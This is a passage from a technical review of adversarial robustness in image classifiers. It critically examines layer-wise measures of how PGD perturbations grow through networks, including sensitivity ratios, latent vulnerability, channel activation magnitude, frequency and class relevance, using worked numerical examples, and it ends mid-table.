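To test whether any disturbance would grow in this way, Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurement with Gaussian noise, which changes each colour value by a random amount, at five levels of severity. The standard network's accuracy fell to 82.7% at the mildest level and 39.9% at the harshest, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 84.9% and 79.5%. The average ratio rose layer by layer under PGD, but under Gaussian noise it peaked in the third layer of the standard network, dropped suddenly and then climbed again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the filters in the lowest layers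 are sensitive to random high-frequency noise.

Noise and attacks of equal size can have very different effects because random changes mostly cancel in a filter's output, while an attacker can choose changes that add up. A 3 × 3 filter reading three colours has 27 weights. Suppose each weight is 1 or −1. If an attacker moves all 27 colour values by 1 in the direction of their weights' signs, the filter's output changes by 27. If each value moves by 1 in a random direction, the output typically changes by the square root of 27, or about 5. For a filter that reads 512 channels and so has 4,608 such weights, the corresponding changes are 4,608 and about 68. No attack can match every filter's weights at once, but PGD chooses changes to the image for their effect on the loss, so it favours patterns that carry through to the class scores.

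The idea that small perturbations grow as they pass through a network predates the sensitivity ratio. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) called it the error amplification effect in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They found it while building denoisers, networks that clean an image before it reaches the classifier. One denoiser learned to restore the original pixels. On strongly attacked ImageNet images (ε = 16), it cut the average distance from the original by more than 60%, from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the accuracy of the Inception-V3 classifier behind it fell from 14.4% to 13.8%.

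To see what had gone wrong, they computed one ratio for each whole layer,

Eₗ = ‖fₗ(xₚ) − fₗ(x)‖₁ / ‖fₗ(x)‖₁

where xₚ is the perturbed picture and fₗ(x) contains the responses of all the layer's units. Averaged over 30 images, the little that the denoiser had left behind grew from layer to layer. By the top it was close to the level of the untreated adversarial images and far above that of Gaussian noise.

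Liao and colleagues then trained a second denoiser to restore the classifier's class scores instead of the pixels. Accuracy against attacks aimed at the classifier alone rose to 69.2%, and the difference at the top layer fell almost to the level produced by Gaussian noise. Surprisingly, the denoised images differed more from the originals in pixel values than the adversarial images did. How much a perturbation grows therefore depends much more on its pattern than on its initial size. Zhang and colleagues added layer-by-layer measurements of an adversarially trained network, which Liao and colleagues had not made.

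### Why the ratio jumps at the ReLU layers

In the table above, the ratio in the standard network rises from 1.54 at conv12 to 20.59 at ReLU12, then falls to 1.88 at conv13. The same rise and fall occurs at every layer shown. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ReLU layers cause the error amplification effect and that convolutional layers counteract it.

That cannot be right if amplification means that a shift gets larger. A ReLU only sets negative values to zero, so if a position is positive on both images, the difference between them stays the same. If it is negative on both, the difference disappears. If it is positive on one and negative on the other, the difference shrinks to the positive value. In symbols,

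|max(a, 0) − max(b, 0)| ≤ |a − b|

for any two numbers a and b. The numerator of the ratio can therefore only fall or stay where it is, so the jump has to come from the denominator. Here is an invented channel with four positions.

| | Natural responses | Adversarial responses | Shift | Natural total (absolute) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ReLU | −3, −2, −0.8, 0.2 | −4, 1, −1.8, 1.2 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
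| After the ReLU | 0, 0, 0, 0.2 | 0, 1, 0, 1.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 10 |

The ReLU cut the shift to a third but multiplied the ratio by ten, because it removed almost all of the natural response. If the last natural value had been −0.2, the natural total after the ReLU would be zero and the ratio undefined, so the published numbers also depend on how the code handles a zero total.

Many versions of VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, including the one that Madaan and colleagues used, have batch normalisation between the convolution and the ReLU. At test time, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a constant and adds another constant. The multiplication cancels out of the ratio and the addition leaves the shift unchanged, so this step, too, could raise the ratio only by shrinking the denominator.

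A few tiny denominators seem to be distorting the ratios. At conv12 in the standard network, the ratio rises smoothly with ε. At ReLU12 it jumps from 5.43 at ε = 1 to 20.60 at ε = 2, then varies between 17.29 and 20.59 with no trend. Averages of ratios often behave this way. If the invented channel has a ratio of 10 on one image, as above, and a shift of 3 and a natural response of 6 on nine others, the ratio on each of those nine is 0.5. The average ratio is then 1.45, and one image accounts for more than two thirds of it. Dividing the total shift of 29 by the total response of 54.2 gives 0.54, which better describes how the channel usually behaves.

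Liao and colleagues' ratio is less affected by this problem because it sums the shifts and the natural responses over all channels before dividing. Suppose a layer has two channels, and one shifts by 2 from a natural response of 0.2 while the other shifts by 1 from a response of 10. The channels' ratios are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05, but the layer's ratio is 3/10.2, or about 0.29.

The drop from ReLU12 to conv13 has a similar explanation. Each channel of conv13 takes input from all 512 channels in the previous layer, so the small activation of a nearly inactive channel is no longer a denominator by itself. Convolution and normalisation can enlarge an absolute shift but a ReLU cannot, which is the reverse of the roles Zhang and colleagues assign to them.

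Part of their claim holds. The next layer receives only what passes the ReLU, so its input from a channel changes completely when that channel goes from nearly inactive to active. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes such changes, with activations appearing under attack in places where the natural image produces none. But the effect on the next layer depends on the shift multiplied by the weights, and we can tell little about either from a ratio of 20. The convolutional rows are the better guide to growth through the network because their totals are much less likely to be close to zero.

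### The vulnerability of a latent feature

Madaan and colleagues avoid denominators altogether. Their vulnerability of a latent feature, vₗₘ, is nearly the same quantity as neuron sensitivity, and the vulnerability of a network is its average over units and layers:

V = average over layers l of [ (1/Nₗ) · Σₘ vₗₘ ]

where Nₗ is the number of units in layer l and the outer average covers the layers before the class scores. A layer of 64 units thus counts as much as one of 512.

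They attacked VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.03, slightly less than 8/255, and averaged the results over five training runs. Some of the networks had been pruned to remove units they could do without. Bayesian pruning, the kind in the table, learns a probability of dropping each unit.

| Network | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Network vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.76% | 13.79% | 0.077 |
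| Standard, with Bayesian pruning | 92.91% | 14.30% | 0.037 |
| Adversarially trained | 87.50% | 49.85% | 0.050 |
| Adversarially trained, with random weights | 86.69% | 51.87% | 0.267 |
| Adversarially trained, with pruning and a penalty on shifts | 88.18% | 56.21% | 0.019 |

Adversarial training reduces the shifts on this measure too, by about a third. As the second row shows, pruning a standard network halved its vulnerability, taking it well below that of the adversarially trained network, but its robust accuracy changed by no more than the variation between runs.

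A pruned unit outputs zero on every image, so its response to the natural image equals its response to the adversarial one and its vulnerability is zero by definition. If all four units in a layer shift by 0.1 and two of them have no influence on the class scores, pruning those two lowers the layer's average vulnerability from 0.1 to 0.05. The other two units shift as before and the class scores are the same, so every attack that worked still works. Madaan and colleagues present this as a benefit, writing that "sparsity suppresses vulnerability to 0", but a zero obtained by pruning does not show whether the remaining features are robust.

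A rough estimate for CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar pictures in 100 classes, suggests that these zeros can explain nearly the whole drop in vulnerability. Madaan and colleagues list the units left in each layer after Bayesian pruning. It kept nearly all the units in the first five layers but only 18 of 512 in the tenth, and about half of a layer on average. If the remaining units shifted as much as the units of the standard network, and all layers had similar shifts, vulnerability would fall from 0.143 to about 0.071. The measured value is 0.067. Robust accuracy was 2.81% before pruning and 3.12% after.

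The same estimate applies to the full method, which combines adversarial training, pruning and the penalty. The full method also kept about half of each layer on CIFAR-100, which by itself would lower the vulnerability of plain adversarial training from 0.079 to about 0.038, close to the measured 0.035. Robust accuracy rose from 19.07% to 22.35%, but the low average vulnerability is poor evidence that more stable features caused the gain.

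Madaan and colleagues' histograms of vulnerability across the first layer's units separate the effects of pruning and adversarial training better than the average does, because they show units with exactly zero vulnerability in a different colour. Bayesian pruning moves some units to zero, adversarial training lowers the vulnerability of all of them, and the full method does both. Adversarial training therefore changes the units that remain, while pruning a standard network does not necessarily do so. They also observe that adversarial training suppresses the shifts at the input level, but later features stay vulnerable.

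In another experiment, they added the penalty to adversarial training without pruning anything. On CIFAR-10, average vulnerability fell from 0.050 to 0.024 and robust accuracy rose from 49.85% to 51.52%. Since no units were removed, the drop means that activations shifted less on average, though some of the reduction could come from smaller responses overall. Pruning without the penalty gave almost the same average vulnerability, 0.022, but robust accuracy was about four points higher, at 55.63%.

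A high average vulnerability also doesn't always mean low robustness. The network with random weights has more than five times the vulnerability of the ordinary adversarially trained one, yet is slightly more robust. It draws new weights each time it processes an image, so its responses to the natural and adversarial images may differ even where the attack had no effect. Randomness cannot explain a similar case on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A network that had standard training and then adversarial training had a vulnerability of 0.412 and a robust accuracy of 88.26%, compared with 0.129 and 0% for the standard network. Like neuron sensitivity, the average does not correct for the overall size of a network's responses.

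The CIFAR-10 comparison is also uncertain because the attack probably stalled on some images. A standard network should have almost no accuracy left at this budget (Zhang and colleagues' had 0.1%), but this one kept 13.79%, and still had 13.68% after 1,000 steps of PGD. The gradient of the loss may have vanished on images where the network was very confident. If the attack did stall, 0.077 understates how far the standard network's units can move, and the true benefit of adversarial training is larger than a third.

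### Later measurements

Work since 2023 mostly confirms that shifts grow towards the end of standard networks, in both convolutional networks and vision transformers. The growth is less even than in Zhang and colleagues' averages.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) made the broadest measurement in *A Few Large Shifts*, to detect adversarial images from how a network's responses change from stage to stage. They tested two ResNets and two VGG networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. At each stage, they computed the mean squared difference between the responses to an image and its perturbed version, then divided it by the previous stage's difference to get a growth factor. If the difference goes from 0.01 to 0.05, the growth factor is 5. They also measured the growth caused by harmless changes (cropping, flipping and random noise) and set a limit for each stage at three standard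 deviations above the mean of that growth.

At least one stage exceeded its limit for 87.5% of the attacked images and 3.6% of the harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest growth factor made up 70% of the sum of all growth factors. So for a typical attacked image, the difference jumps at one point rather than building up evenly. Averaging over many images can smooth out these jumps if they occur in different places.

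The jump occurs at different stages depending on the network and dataset. On CIFAR-10 it was most often the last step, from the final features to the class scores. On CIFAR-100, and in the ResNets on ImageNet, it was the entry to the last block of convolutions. In the VGG networks on ImageNet it was the first block, which does not fit the pattern of late growth. The 70% figure should be read with some caution because it uses the growth factors without comparing them to the harmless reference. A stage that enlarges all its responses would dominate the sum however the image had been changed. Yun and colleagues did not repeat this comparison for adversarially trained networks.

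*Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) also finds that natural and adversarial images separate before the last convolutional layer. It tests one pre-trained model per architecture and leaves robust models to future work.

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers, called a token, which every layer updates. An additional token gathers information for the final classification. Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, followed this additional token through the twelve layers of a standard transformer, ViT-B, for 500 pairs of natural and attacked ImageNet images. They compared the tokens in each pair using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of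 their magnitude. The tokens were very similar in the first three layers, drifted apart over the next six and diverged sharply in the last three.

Much of that final divergence follows from the attack's goal, which was to make the picture's final representation match that of a chosen picture from another class rather than to raise the loss. Reaching that goal required a large change in the last layer. The small differences in the early layers are more informative, because the attack did not require them to be small.

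Islam and colleagues also listed the top 2% of neurons in each layer by activation times gradient, for the natural picture and for the attacked one. In the last three layers, up to 60–70% of the neurons on the attacked picture's list were missing from the natural one, but the share fell sharply in the final layer. This measures importance rather than shift, but it means that not every sign of an attack can be assumed to keep growing until the output.

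Comparisons with adversarially trained networks are much rarer. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) makes one using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similar two sets of features are. Natural and adversarial images produced similar features in adversarially trained networks and dissimilar ones in standard networks. This held for all three training methods the paper examined, one using labels and two using contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same picture. It also reports that making the features more similar improves robustness, especially near the end of the network. These results support the contrast that Zhang and colleagues found between the two kinds of network, and they don't rely on any unit's denominator because the measure compares whole sets of features.

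Evidence for vision transformers is even more limited. Despite its title, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) studies common corruptions such as blur. Transformers fine-tuned on a corruption tended to reach the correct class at an earlier layer than the original model, but this improvement did not carry over to other families of corruption. The experiment does not show whether a transformer trained against PGD would also have steady late layers.

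## Channel activation magnitude and frequency

Neuron sensitivity and related scores ignore the direction of a shift, but Bai and colleagues preserved it by describing a network's responses to natural and adversarial images separately. For each channel, they measured the magnitude of its average response and how often it responds at all. They studied the 512 channels in the penultimate layer of ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using PGD-20 as the attack.

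### The two scores

Both scores start from aₘ(x), the pooled response of channel m to an image x. The channel activation magnitude is the average of this response over N images:

Mₘ = (1/N) · Σᵢ aₘ(xᵢ)

The same average over the adversarial versions gives M′ₘ, and the gap between the two is the average activation shift with its sign:

M′ₘ − Mₘ = (1/N) · Σᵢ [aₘ(x′ᵢ) − aₘ(xᵢ)]

Suppose an attack raises a channel's activation from 1 to 3 on one image and lowers it from 3 to 1 on another. The average magnitude is 2 for both the natural and adversarial images, so the gap is zero even though the activation changed by 2 on each image. A nonzero gap therefore shows that the channel's activation changed, but a gap of zero doesn't rule out a change.

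Activation frequency counts images instead. A channel is active on an image if its pooled response exceeds a threshold τ:

Fₘ = number of images xᵢ with aₘ(xᵢ) > τ

Bai and colleagues set the threshold τ to 1% of the largest activation among the 512 channels. For each class, they counted the images that activate each channel. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the frequency ranges from 0 to 1,000. If the largest activation is 5, the threshold is 0.05. A channel with an activation of 0.06 counts as active, just like the one at 5, but a channel at 0.04 does not.

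### Standard networks

In both standard networks, adversarial images generally produced higher activation magnitudes than natural ones. Bai and colleagues call this a signal-boosting effect and say it makes distortions accumulate on the way to the output.

The activation frequencies, reported only for ResNets, were more even across channels under attack. Adversarial images often activated channels that natural images of the same class rarely activated, and they activated the usual channels less often. The pattern held for other CIFAR-10 classes. It also appeared in a standard ResNet-152 on 5,900 ImageNet pictures of dogs, under a stronger attack with ε = 16/255.

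A general rise in magnitude would not by itself cause a misclassification. If every pooled response grew by 20%, every weighted sum in the final layer would too and, ignoring the bias terms, the same class would still have the highest score. The rise may be a by-product of PGD, which keeps raising the loss after the prediction has changed, since stronger responses can widen the wrong class's lead. An attack that stops as soon as the prediction changes would show how much of the rise is necessary for the error.

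The frequency result looks closer to a cause. Bai and colleagues describe the rarely active channels as redundant, meaning that they contribute little to predicting the class, and argue that they add unwanted variation when an attack activates them. But frequency alone cannot identify channels that are important despite being rarely active. A channel that airplanes rarely activate may be essential for recognising ships. It may also have a large negative weight for "airplane", so that it affects the airplane score whenever it is active.

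The frequencies might also even out simply because the natural images all belong to one class, while the attack moves them into several. Suppose all 1,000 airplane images activate only channel A. The attack makes the classifier label 400 of them as birds, 400 as ships and 200 as trucks, and these activate channels B, C and D respectively. The frequencies of the four channels go from 1,000, 0, 0 and 0 to 0, 400, 400 and 200. They are far more even, although each image still activates exactly one channel.

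One could separate this mixing of classes from a real spread of activity by counting the active channels per image, or by comparing attacked airplane images that the network classifies as birds with natural bird images. The dog images are a partial control. They cover more than a hundred breeds, each its own class, so an attack that changes the prediction from one breed to another should not make the channels as a group respond more evenly, though an attack that changes it to something other than a dog could.

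### How the plots affect the findings

Bai and colleagues plot the magnitudes as two curves, one for natural and one for adversarial images, with the 512 channels in descending order of magnitude. They do not specify whether both curves use the same channel order. If each curve is sorted separately, the hundredth point on each may represent a different channel, and the distance between the two points would then not show how much any one channel's magnitude changed.

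If three channels have natural magnitudes of 3, 2 and 1 and adversarial magnitudes of 1, 2 and 3, plotting both sets in the same channel order shows the first channel falling by 2 and the third rising by 2. Sorting each set separately produces two identical curves, which hide these changes. The magnitude plots are therefore not reliable evidence about individual channels. The overall rise in the plots does not depend on the order, because reordering the channels does not change their average magnitude.

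Later studies used the same channel order for both curves. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, sorted the channels by their weight for the class. *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* (2022) sorted them by their natural magnitude. The 2022 paper also used each channel's largest value instead of its mean, so its magnitudes are not directly comparable with those in the other studies.

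The scale of the plots is a more serious uncertainty, because it could affect the overall rise too. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 1, which may mean that Bai and colleagues rescaled the averages, though they don't mention doing so. Yan and colleagues measured the same quantity and divided the averages by their largest absolute value. Dividing both curves by the same number is harmless, but dividing each by its own maximum can create a rise where there is none:

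| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural magnitude | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial magnitude | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Natural, divided by 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial, divided by 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No channel in this invented example responds more strongly to the adversarial images, and two respond less. After the division, the adversarial curve is higher everywhere except at the first channel, where the curves meet. The higher curve reflects only a more even distribution across channels, which is already visible in the frequencies. If Bai and colleagues scaled their curves this way, their two findings may be largely the same.

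The frequency plots avoid the first problem. Bai and colleagues sorted both curves by natural frequency, so the distance between them at any point is the change in one channel's count. But this order makes the adversarial frequencies look more even than they are. Suppose four channels have natural frequencies of 900, 600, 300 and 0, and respective adversarial frequencies of 300, 900, 0 and 600. Both sets contain the same four numbers, so they are equally uneven. But the average of the first two channels drops from 750 to 600 and the average of the last two rises from 150 to 300, which makes the frequencies seem to have evened out. Separately sorted curves would better show whether they really had, because they would let readers compare the spread of the two sets.

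The threshold depends on each network's largest activation, which limits comparisons between networks. If the largest activation is 5 in one network and 20 in another, the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.2, and a response of 0.1 counts as active only in the first. For this reason, Bai and colleagues compare natural with adversarial images within one network and warn against comparing frequencies across networks. A lower count in an adversarially trained network does not mean that the network uses fewer channels than a standard one.

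Even within one network, the threshold could matter if the code recalculates it for each image, which the definition leaves open. Suppose an attack lowers the strongest response from 5 to 3. The threshold then drops from 0.05 to 0.03, and a channel whose response stays at 0.04 becomes active. Only very weak responses can cross the threshold this way. In adversarially trained networks, Bai and colleagues found the same general pattern with thresholds of 0.5% and 5%, so the result there does not seem to depend on the exact choice of 1%.

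### What adversarial training changes

The gap in magnitude was much smaller in the adversarially trained networks, which Bai and colleagues attributed to adversarial images producing weaker responses than in the standard networks. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, plotted the average strength of activations after the last block of a ResNet-18 and also found similar distributions for natural and adversarial images in their baseline network. (All the baselines in their accuracy tests had some form of adversarial training.) Individual channels can still shift a lot when the distributions are similar, as with separately sorted curves.

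The activation frequencies for natural and adversarial images also moved closer together, but a gap remained. In the adversarially trained ResNet-18, adversarial images still activated channels ranked about 350 to 500, which natural images of the class rarely activate. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the remaining excess activity was at ranks 250 to 400. In an adversarially trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet, adversarial frequencies also stayed above the natural ones. Bai and colleagues conclude that adversarial training corrects the high magnitudes but not the uniform activation.

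Each plot has its own channel order, so a rank does not identify the same channel across networks. Channel 400 in the standard network's plot and channel 400 in the adversarially trained network's plot share only their position in their networks' natural rankings. The result therefore does not mean that adversarial training left a fixed group of channels unrepaired.

The leftover activity may also come mainly from images on which the attack succeeded. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 84.27% of natural images correctly and 46.50% of attacked ones, so PGD-20 still turned correct classifications into errors for more than a third of the test set. An attacked airplane image that the network classifies as a ship should activate some ship channels. If attacked images that keep their correct label activate the rare channels no more often than natural images do, the residual gap results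 from the remaining errors and does not explain them.

### The Lipschitz explanation

Bai and colleagues attribute the smaller magnitude gap to a lower Lipschitz constant in the deeper layers, those close to the output. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖

holds for every input x and every change δ. It limits how far the output can move for a given change in the input. Let f be the part of the network from the image to the penultimate layer, and let the perturbation have length 0.5. If L is 10, the responses can move by at most 5, and if L is 3, by at most 1.5.

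A lower constant would therefore reduce the largest possible gap. The limit applies equally to rises and falls, so it does not explain why adversarial images produce stronger rather than weaker responses in a standard network.

The evidence for the lower constant is indirect. Bai and colleagues cite two papers for it, including *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (Kumari, Singh and colleagues, 2019). Kumari and colleagues estimated the constant near each test image, both for whole networks and for the parts that run from a hidden layer to the output. The whole network had a lower value after adversarial training, but the parts showed no such pattern. When they also attacked the hidden layers directly, adversarially trained networks were generally less accurate than under attacks on the image, although some robustness returned in the last layers.

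Neither estimate covers the part of the network that matters here, from the image to the penultimate layer. If h is that part and g is the rest, the constants satisfy

L(g ∘ h) ≤ L(g) · L(h)

where g ∘ h is the whole network. A lower constant for the whole, without a lower one for g, would be consistent with a change in h. It does not prove one, because the left side can be far below the right. When h stretches the image mostly in directions that g ignores, for example, the whole network can be smooth although h is not. Kumari and colleagues also estimated the constants with random noise, which may miss the directions in which the output moves most.

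Zhang and colleagues found lower sensitivity ratios after adversarial training, which is better evidence for the idea that this training limits responses in late layers. They measured how actual attacks affected the relevant part of the network, though not its Lipschitz constant. But most of the difference between their two networks arose several layers earlier, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on the deepest layers alone.

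### Changes inside a channel

Pooling also hides changes that cancel out within a channel's map. The published version of the element-wise scaling study (2023) makes this objection to channel-level methods, reporting that adversarial images change only some elements in a channel's map, so treating the channel as a whole loses information.

How much this matters depends on the layer. In ResNet-18, the final linear layer receives only the pooled responses, so the class scores cannot change if a channel's activity moves from the left of the map to the right and its mean stays the same. In earlier layers, the next filter reads the map position by position, so the same movement could change its output considerably. The objection is therefore weak against Bai and colleagues' penultimate-layer measurements, but it would be strong against the same scores in the middle of a network.

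The 2022 preprint *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* tested the idea with a module that multiplies each element of a map by its own factor. Adding the module to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 44.33% to 64.84%. Most of this gain was an artefact of the attack. When the attack concentrated on the module, accuracy fell to 46.66%, 2.3 points above the network without it. Scaling each element separately may help a little, but the preprint doesn't test the channel-level methods against the same series of attacks, so the experiment doesn't establish that element-wise scaling is better.

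### Does a smaller gap mean a more robust network?

Bai and colleagues propose that, within a model, robustness improves as channel activation frequencies on adversarial examples get closer to those on natural examples. To test whether the unwanted activity causes errors, they added a small classifier that learns how much each channel matters to each class, then used its weights to suppress the less important channels. This raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 46.50% to 48.88%. Accuracy was 44.20% with the extra classifier but no suppression, so the classifier alone does not explain the gain.

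Results under stronger attacks cast doubt on that gain. When Yan and colleagues attacked one of the added classifiers with PGD-20, the network with suppression reached 45.29% accuracy, compared with 46.62% for ordinary adversarial training. Gonçalves and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 and found a small gain under PGD-20, from 49.12% to 50.02%, but a loss under AutoAttack, from 44.28% to 43.40%. Bai and colleagues had reported an AutoAttack gain for their own networks, from 41.90% to 44.74% at the end of training. These conflicting results give little basis for claiming that suppression makes a network more robust. Yan and colleagues add that the original experiments did not establish that the suppressed channels were the ones the attack had over-activated.

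Two later networks also fit the proposal poorly. The element-wise module made natural and adversarial activations less alike than ordinary adversarial training did, yet the network was slightly more robust, even under the attack aimed at the module. Gonçalves and colleagues built a module that weakens some channels more than others, depending on the image. In the network trained with it, adversarial images produced a separate group of weak activations, absent for natural images, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.28% to 47.28%.

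These results are possible because the predicted class depends on the weighted sum of the responses, which can stay nearly the same while the responses change. If two channels have equal weights for every class, an attack that raises one by 2 and lowers the other by 2 alters both magnitudes and may alter both frequencies, but leaves every class score unchanged. Conversely, a network that gave the same responses to every image would have no gap but would be useless as a classifier.

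## Channel shifts sorted by their effect on the true class

Channel activation magnitude shows whether a channel's activation rose or fell, but a rise can help or hurt the true class, depending on the sign of the channel's final-layer weight for that class. Yan and colleagues therefore sorted the channels by these weights before comparing natural with adversarial images.

### Channel relevance

Suppose we add the same small amount δ to every position in the map of channel m and leave the other channels alone. Yan and colleagues define the channel's relevance to class k as the rate at which the class's score then changes:

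gₖₘ = ∂zₖ / ∂δ (at δ = 0) = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂zₖ / ∂fₘ(i, j)

Channels with a relevance above zero count as positively relevant to the class. All others count as negatively relevant, including any that have no effect on it.

At the penultimate layer, the relevance is the final-layer weight wₖₘ. Adding δ to every position raises the channel's mean by δ, and the linear layer multiplies that rise by wₖₘ, so the score changes by wₖₘ · δ. The gradient for a single position is smaller. In a 4 × 4 map with a weight of 0.8, it is 0.8 / 16 = 0.05. The weight is the same for every image, so the channels have one ordering per class. In earlier layers the relevance can vary from image to image, because the ReLUs that follow may pass a change on one image and block it on another.

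A channel's effect on the true class's average score is its average shift multiplied by its weight for that class, as in these three invented channels.

| Channel | Weight for the true class | Natural magnitude | Adversarial magnitude | Change in the true class's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.5 | +0.3 |
| C | −0.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.2 |

All three magnitudes change by 1.5. Channels B and C both rise, but only the rise in C lowers the true class's score. The attack lowers that score by 2.4 in total, and C accounts for half of the drop.

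The sign of a weight can still be misleading, because a classification depends on the gap between two scores. A channel might have a weight of −0.1 for "automobile" and −0.5 for "truck". If its activation rises by 2, the automobile score falls by 0.2 and the truck score falls by 1, so the gap shifts by 0.8 in favor of "automobile". The channel is negatively relevant to "automobile", but raising its activation makes the classifier less likely to mistake an automobile for a truck.

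Under the usual training loss, the updates to a channel's weights for the ten classes always add up to zero, and the weights start out small and random, so their average stays near zero. A positive weight therefore means, roughly, that the channel favours the class more than it favours the average class. An attacker, however, only has to raise one other class's score above the true class's score.

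### Natural and adversarial profiles

Yan and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one on natural images and one on PGD-10 images with ε = 8/255. For one class at a time, they measured each penultimate-layer channel's activation magnitude and frequency on the class's natural test images and on the PGD-20 versions. They plotted the 512 channels in descending order of their weight for the class. Robust accuracy over all ten classes was 0% for the standard network and 46.6% for the adversarially trained one.

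In the standard network, natural images activated the positively relevant channels strongly and often. The attack lowered activation in those channels and raised it in the negatively relevant ones, and both changes reduce the true class's score.

Some of this follows from the attack's design. PGD raises the loss, usually by lowering the true class's score, which it can do only by lowering channels with positive weights or raising channels with negative ones. It could have done just one of these, but the plots show both. How much each contributes is unknown, because Yan and colleagues did not multiply the shifts by the weights and add them up.

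The rise in the negatively relevant channels may also be a result of the wrong answers rather than their cause, since a channel that counts against "automobile" often supports some other class. The errors may originate in earlier layers.

In the adversarially trained network, the natural and adversarial profiles were much closer. Attacked images activated the positively relevant channels more than in the standard network and the negatively relevant ones less. The profiles still differed at the far end of the ordering, where about 150 of the channels ranked 350th to 512th for "automobile" responded much more strongly to attacked images than to natural ones. Bai and colleagues had found similar leftover activity in channels that natural images rarely activate. Sorting the channels by weight also shows that this activity lowers the true class's score.

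As in the networks of Bai and colleagues, the gap may come mainly from images on which the attack succeeded, which here were 31% of the automobiles. If a channel's response rises from 0.1 to 0.5 on those images and stays at 0.1 on the rest, its average more than doubles, to 0.22.

The activation frequencies are safer evidence than the magnitudes, which Yan and colleagues may have scaled separately for natural and adversarial images.

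Closer profiles do not guarantee a more robust network either. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej and Cloninger (2026) compared three kinds of adversarial training in small fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits. They found that the defences can rank in opposite orders on robust accuracy and on the stability of the internal representations.

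### Why automobiles are more robust than cats

Adversarial training protects some classes far better than others. Under PGD-20, Yan and colleagues' network still recognised 69.0% of automobiles but only 16.7% of cats. In automobile images, the channels with larger weights for "automobile" generally had larger activations, whereas the most active channels in cat images ranked between 26th and 125th by their weight for "cat". Yan and colleagues suggest that a class is more robust when the channels with larger weights for it are also more active.

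A prediction is plausibly harder to overturn when the largest activations fall on the channels with the largest weights, because this raises the class score and often widens its lead over the other classes. For example, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, activations of 3, 2 and 1 give a score of 14, while activations of 1, 2 and 3 give only 10, although the total activation is the same.

But two classes in one network are weak evidence for a general rule. If alignment had nothing to do with robustness, the better aligned of two classes would still be more robust half the time. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (Yan, 2022), a doctoral thesis that restates the study, also has profiles for airplanes, ships and frogs, but not for deer, another weak class (25.5% robust accuracy). The claim about weak classes therefore rests on cats alone. A better test would compute the rank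 correlation between weights and natural activations for each of the ten classes and compare it with the ten robust accuracies.

Later work has confirmed the gap between classes but not this explanation for it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) had already reported that adversarial training widens the differences between CIFAR-10 classes in a ResNet-18, and *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found larger differences than in standard training on several datasets. In a student paper at Brown University, Ahn traced the gaps in CIFAR-100 mainly to differences in how hard each class is to learn from natural images, which adversarial training then magnifies. Medi, Jung and Keuper (2024), in *FAIR-TAT*, also describe how distinctive classes become more robust while hard ones do worse.

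If difficulty is the main cause, poor alignment may be one of its effects. Cats vary a lot and resemble dogs, so a network may learn few channels that respond strongly to cats and to little else. The class would then have a badly aligned profile and a small lead over other classes. Comparing classes with the same natural accuracy but different alignment would help to separate the two explanations.

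A class can be weak because its own images are easily misclassified, because other classes' images are easily misclassified as belonging to it, or both. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, examined six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Under PGD with ε = 8/255, deer were classified correctly least often, whereas in the network of Yan and colleagues cats did worse than deer. The six networks most often misclassified images of other animals and objects as "cat", and targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 succeeded more often with "cat" as the target than with "deer". The profiles of Yan and colleagues cover only the first kind of weakness, because each one averages over images that belong to the class. One could study the second by measuring how much attacks on other classes' images raise the channels that favour "cat".

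Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) came closest to testing the alignment idea in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*. They used the same two quantities, activations and final-layer weights, for all ten CIFAR-10 classes. For each adversarial image, they multiplied every channel's activation by its weight for the true class, then averaged these products over the images in each class to get a list of channel contributions. They compared the lists for every pair of classes by cosine similarity and added up the positive values. A high total means that the network relies on the same channels for several classes.

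They tracked this total through adversarial training. Robust accuracy on test images typically peaks partway through and then declines while the training loss keeps falling, a problem called robust overfitting.

| Stage of training | Total similarity | Robust accuracy |
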